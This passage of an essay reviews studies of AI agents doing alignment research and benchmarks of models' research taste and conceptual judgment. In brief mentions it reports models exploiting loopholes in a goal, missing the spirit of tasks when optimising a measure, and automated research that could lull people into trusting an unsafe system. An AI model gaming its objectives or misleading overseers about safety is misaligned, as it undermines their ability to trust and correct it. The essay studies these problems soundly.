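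Seven cases is also a small sample, and they are on the list because they became well known. Nobody has counted the concepts that alignment researchers invented and dropped, so the sample cannot show how often reflection produces something useful. Some of the classifications are arguable. Superposition could count as an experimental discovery, since researchers saw the strange neurons before they had the mathematics. The concepts from reflection date from 2008 to 2019, and the two that began with observations of trained networks are the most recent, possibly only because researchers had little to observe in the early years.

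These accounts of the concepts' origins rely heavily on memory and on published papers, which usually leave out false starts. Wei Dai's account is unusually detailed, but he wrote it about fourteen years after proposing his theory, and the sequence of interests he describes may look more orderly in hindsight than it was. Such recollections call for caution, since Darwin remembered a sudden insight that his notebooks do not support.

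### Solving a problem that someone has defined

AI systems have recently begun to do alignment research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes nine copies of Claude working on how to train a strong model using a weaker model's labels. After 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, they reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the result is as good as training on correct labels.

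In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 proposed ways to train a small open model and tested each in about half an hour. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect one, so raising a test result from 60 to 90 percent would score 75 percent. The best methods closed between 26 percent of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96 percent, for exploiting loopholes in a goal. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen.

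For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven problems the researchers worked on, taking an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

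The agents worked somewhat like a chain of short-lived copies, since each attempt began in a fresh session and the agent knew about earlier work only from a memory file and a shared forum. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent, although they ran each version only once. By contrast, players in the mathematics relay often got little from their predecessors' notes. The forum may have worked better because every result on it came with a score, so an agent did not have to judge whether a predecessor was right.

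The agents mostly used already published ideas. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods followed one known technique. When an AI judge rejected proposals that were not novel enough, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64. The human ideas scored 36. The more novel method did worse than the usual one in an open-ended audit of sycophancy, but on power seeking, a more novel method did much better. So the agents can produce unusual methods when asked, but people still set the question that those methods answered.

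Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimize if nobody has built a test for a failure. Emergent misalignment is an example, since in 2024 no benchmark checked whether training on insecure code changed a model's views about humanity. Agents that run hundreds of experiments will have many chances to notice such side effects, but only if they look at more than the score. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three research runs at the organization Arcadia Impact, reports that models often misunderstood the spirit of a task when people gave them a measure to improve.

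### Choosing and judging problems

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark supplies the problem and tests the other two skills. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts while using less than half as much computing power for its experiments. This is strong evidence that models are good experimenters, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they can come up with new questions.

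*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to that part by testing whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs in which one researcher confidently preferred one proposal by a wide margin. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60 percent of the time, and the other models did no better than chance.

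Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Doing well on those tests therefore does not guarantee this kind of judgment. With only 92 pairs, however, small differences between models mean little.

Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance, and even after discussion they clearly beat chance only when they were very confident. A reader pointed out in the comments on *TASTE* that the models had no discussion, and one of its authors agreed that the fairer comparison is between models and pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The benchmark shows that models do not reproduce the experts' considered preferences, but those preferences are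 not a very reliable guide to which research is worth doing.

Models do better at judging arguments. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Opus 5 a score of 73.6, against an estimated achievable maximum of about 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024. Fable 5 correctly answered 98 percent of the index's 407 questions on decision theory, which include cases where a model deals with near copies of itself. Puzzles like these led Wei Dai to updateless decision theory, but he first had to decide that they revealed a fault in the existing theories, whereas Fable 5 answered questions that experts had already solved.

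*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on producing ideas by giving them research literature up to 2025 and comparing more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched people in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. The test rewards predicting what other people will do, so a proposal that nobody else had would score badly.

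A lack of new concepts could be dangerous if people hand alignment research over to AI. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that automated research could persuade people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them. A reader commenting on the paper compares this to the automation of aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s. Engineers checked that autopilots met their specifications, but planes still flew into the ground while the autopilot worked as specified. Human-factors researchers from outside the engineering teams introduced the concept of mode confusion, in which pilots misunderstand what the automation is doing. More testing against the specification would not have revealed the problem, because the specification left out what the pilots believed.

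None of these tests would reliably detect a new concept produced by a model. In 2008 many AI researchers would probably have rated Omohundro's paper below a proposal to improve an existing program, and a model that ranked the paper higher would have lost points on a benchmark of their preferences. Low scores on *TASTE* could therefore reflect originality, but unreliable judgment is a more likely explanation, since Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.
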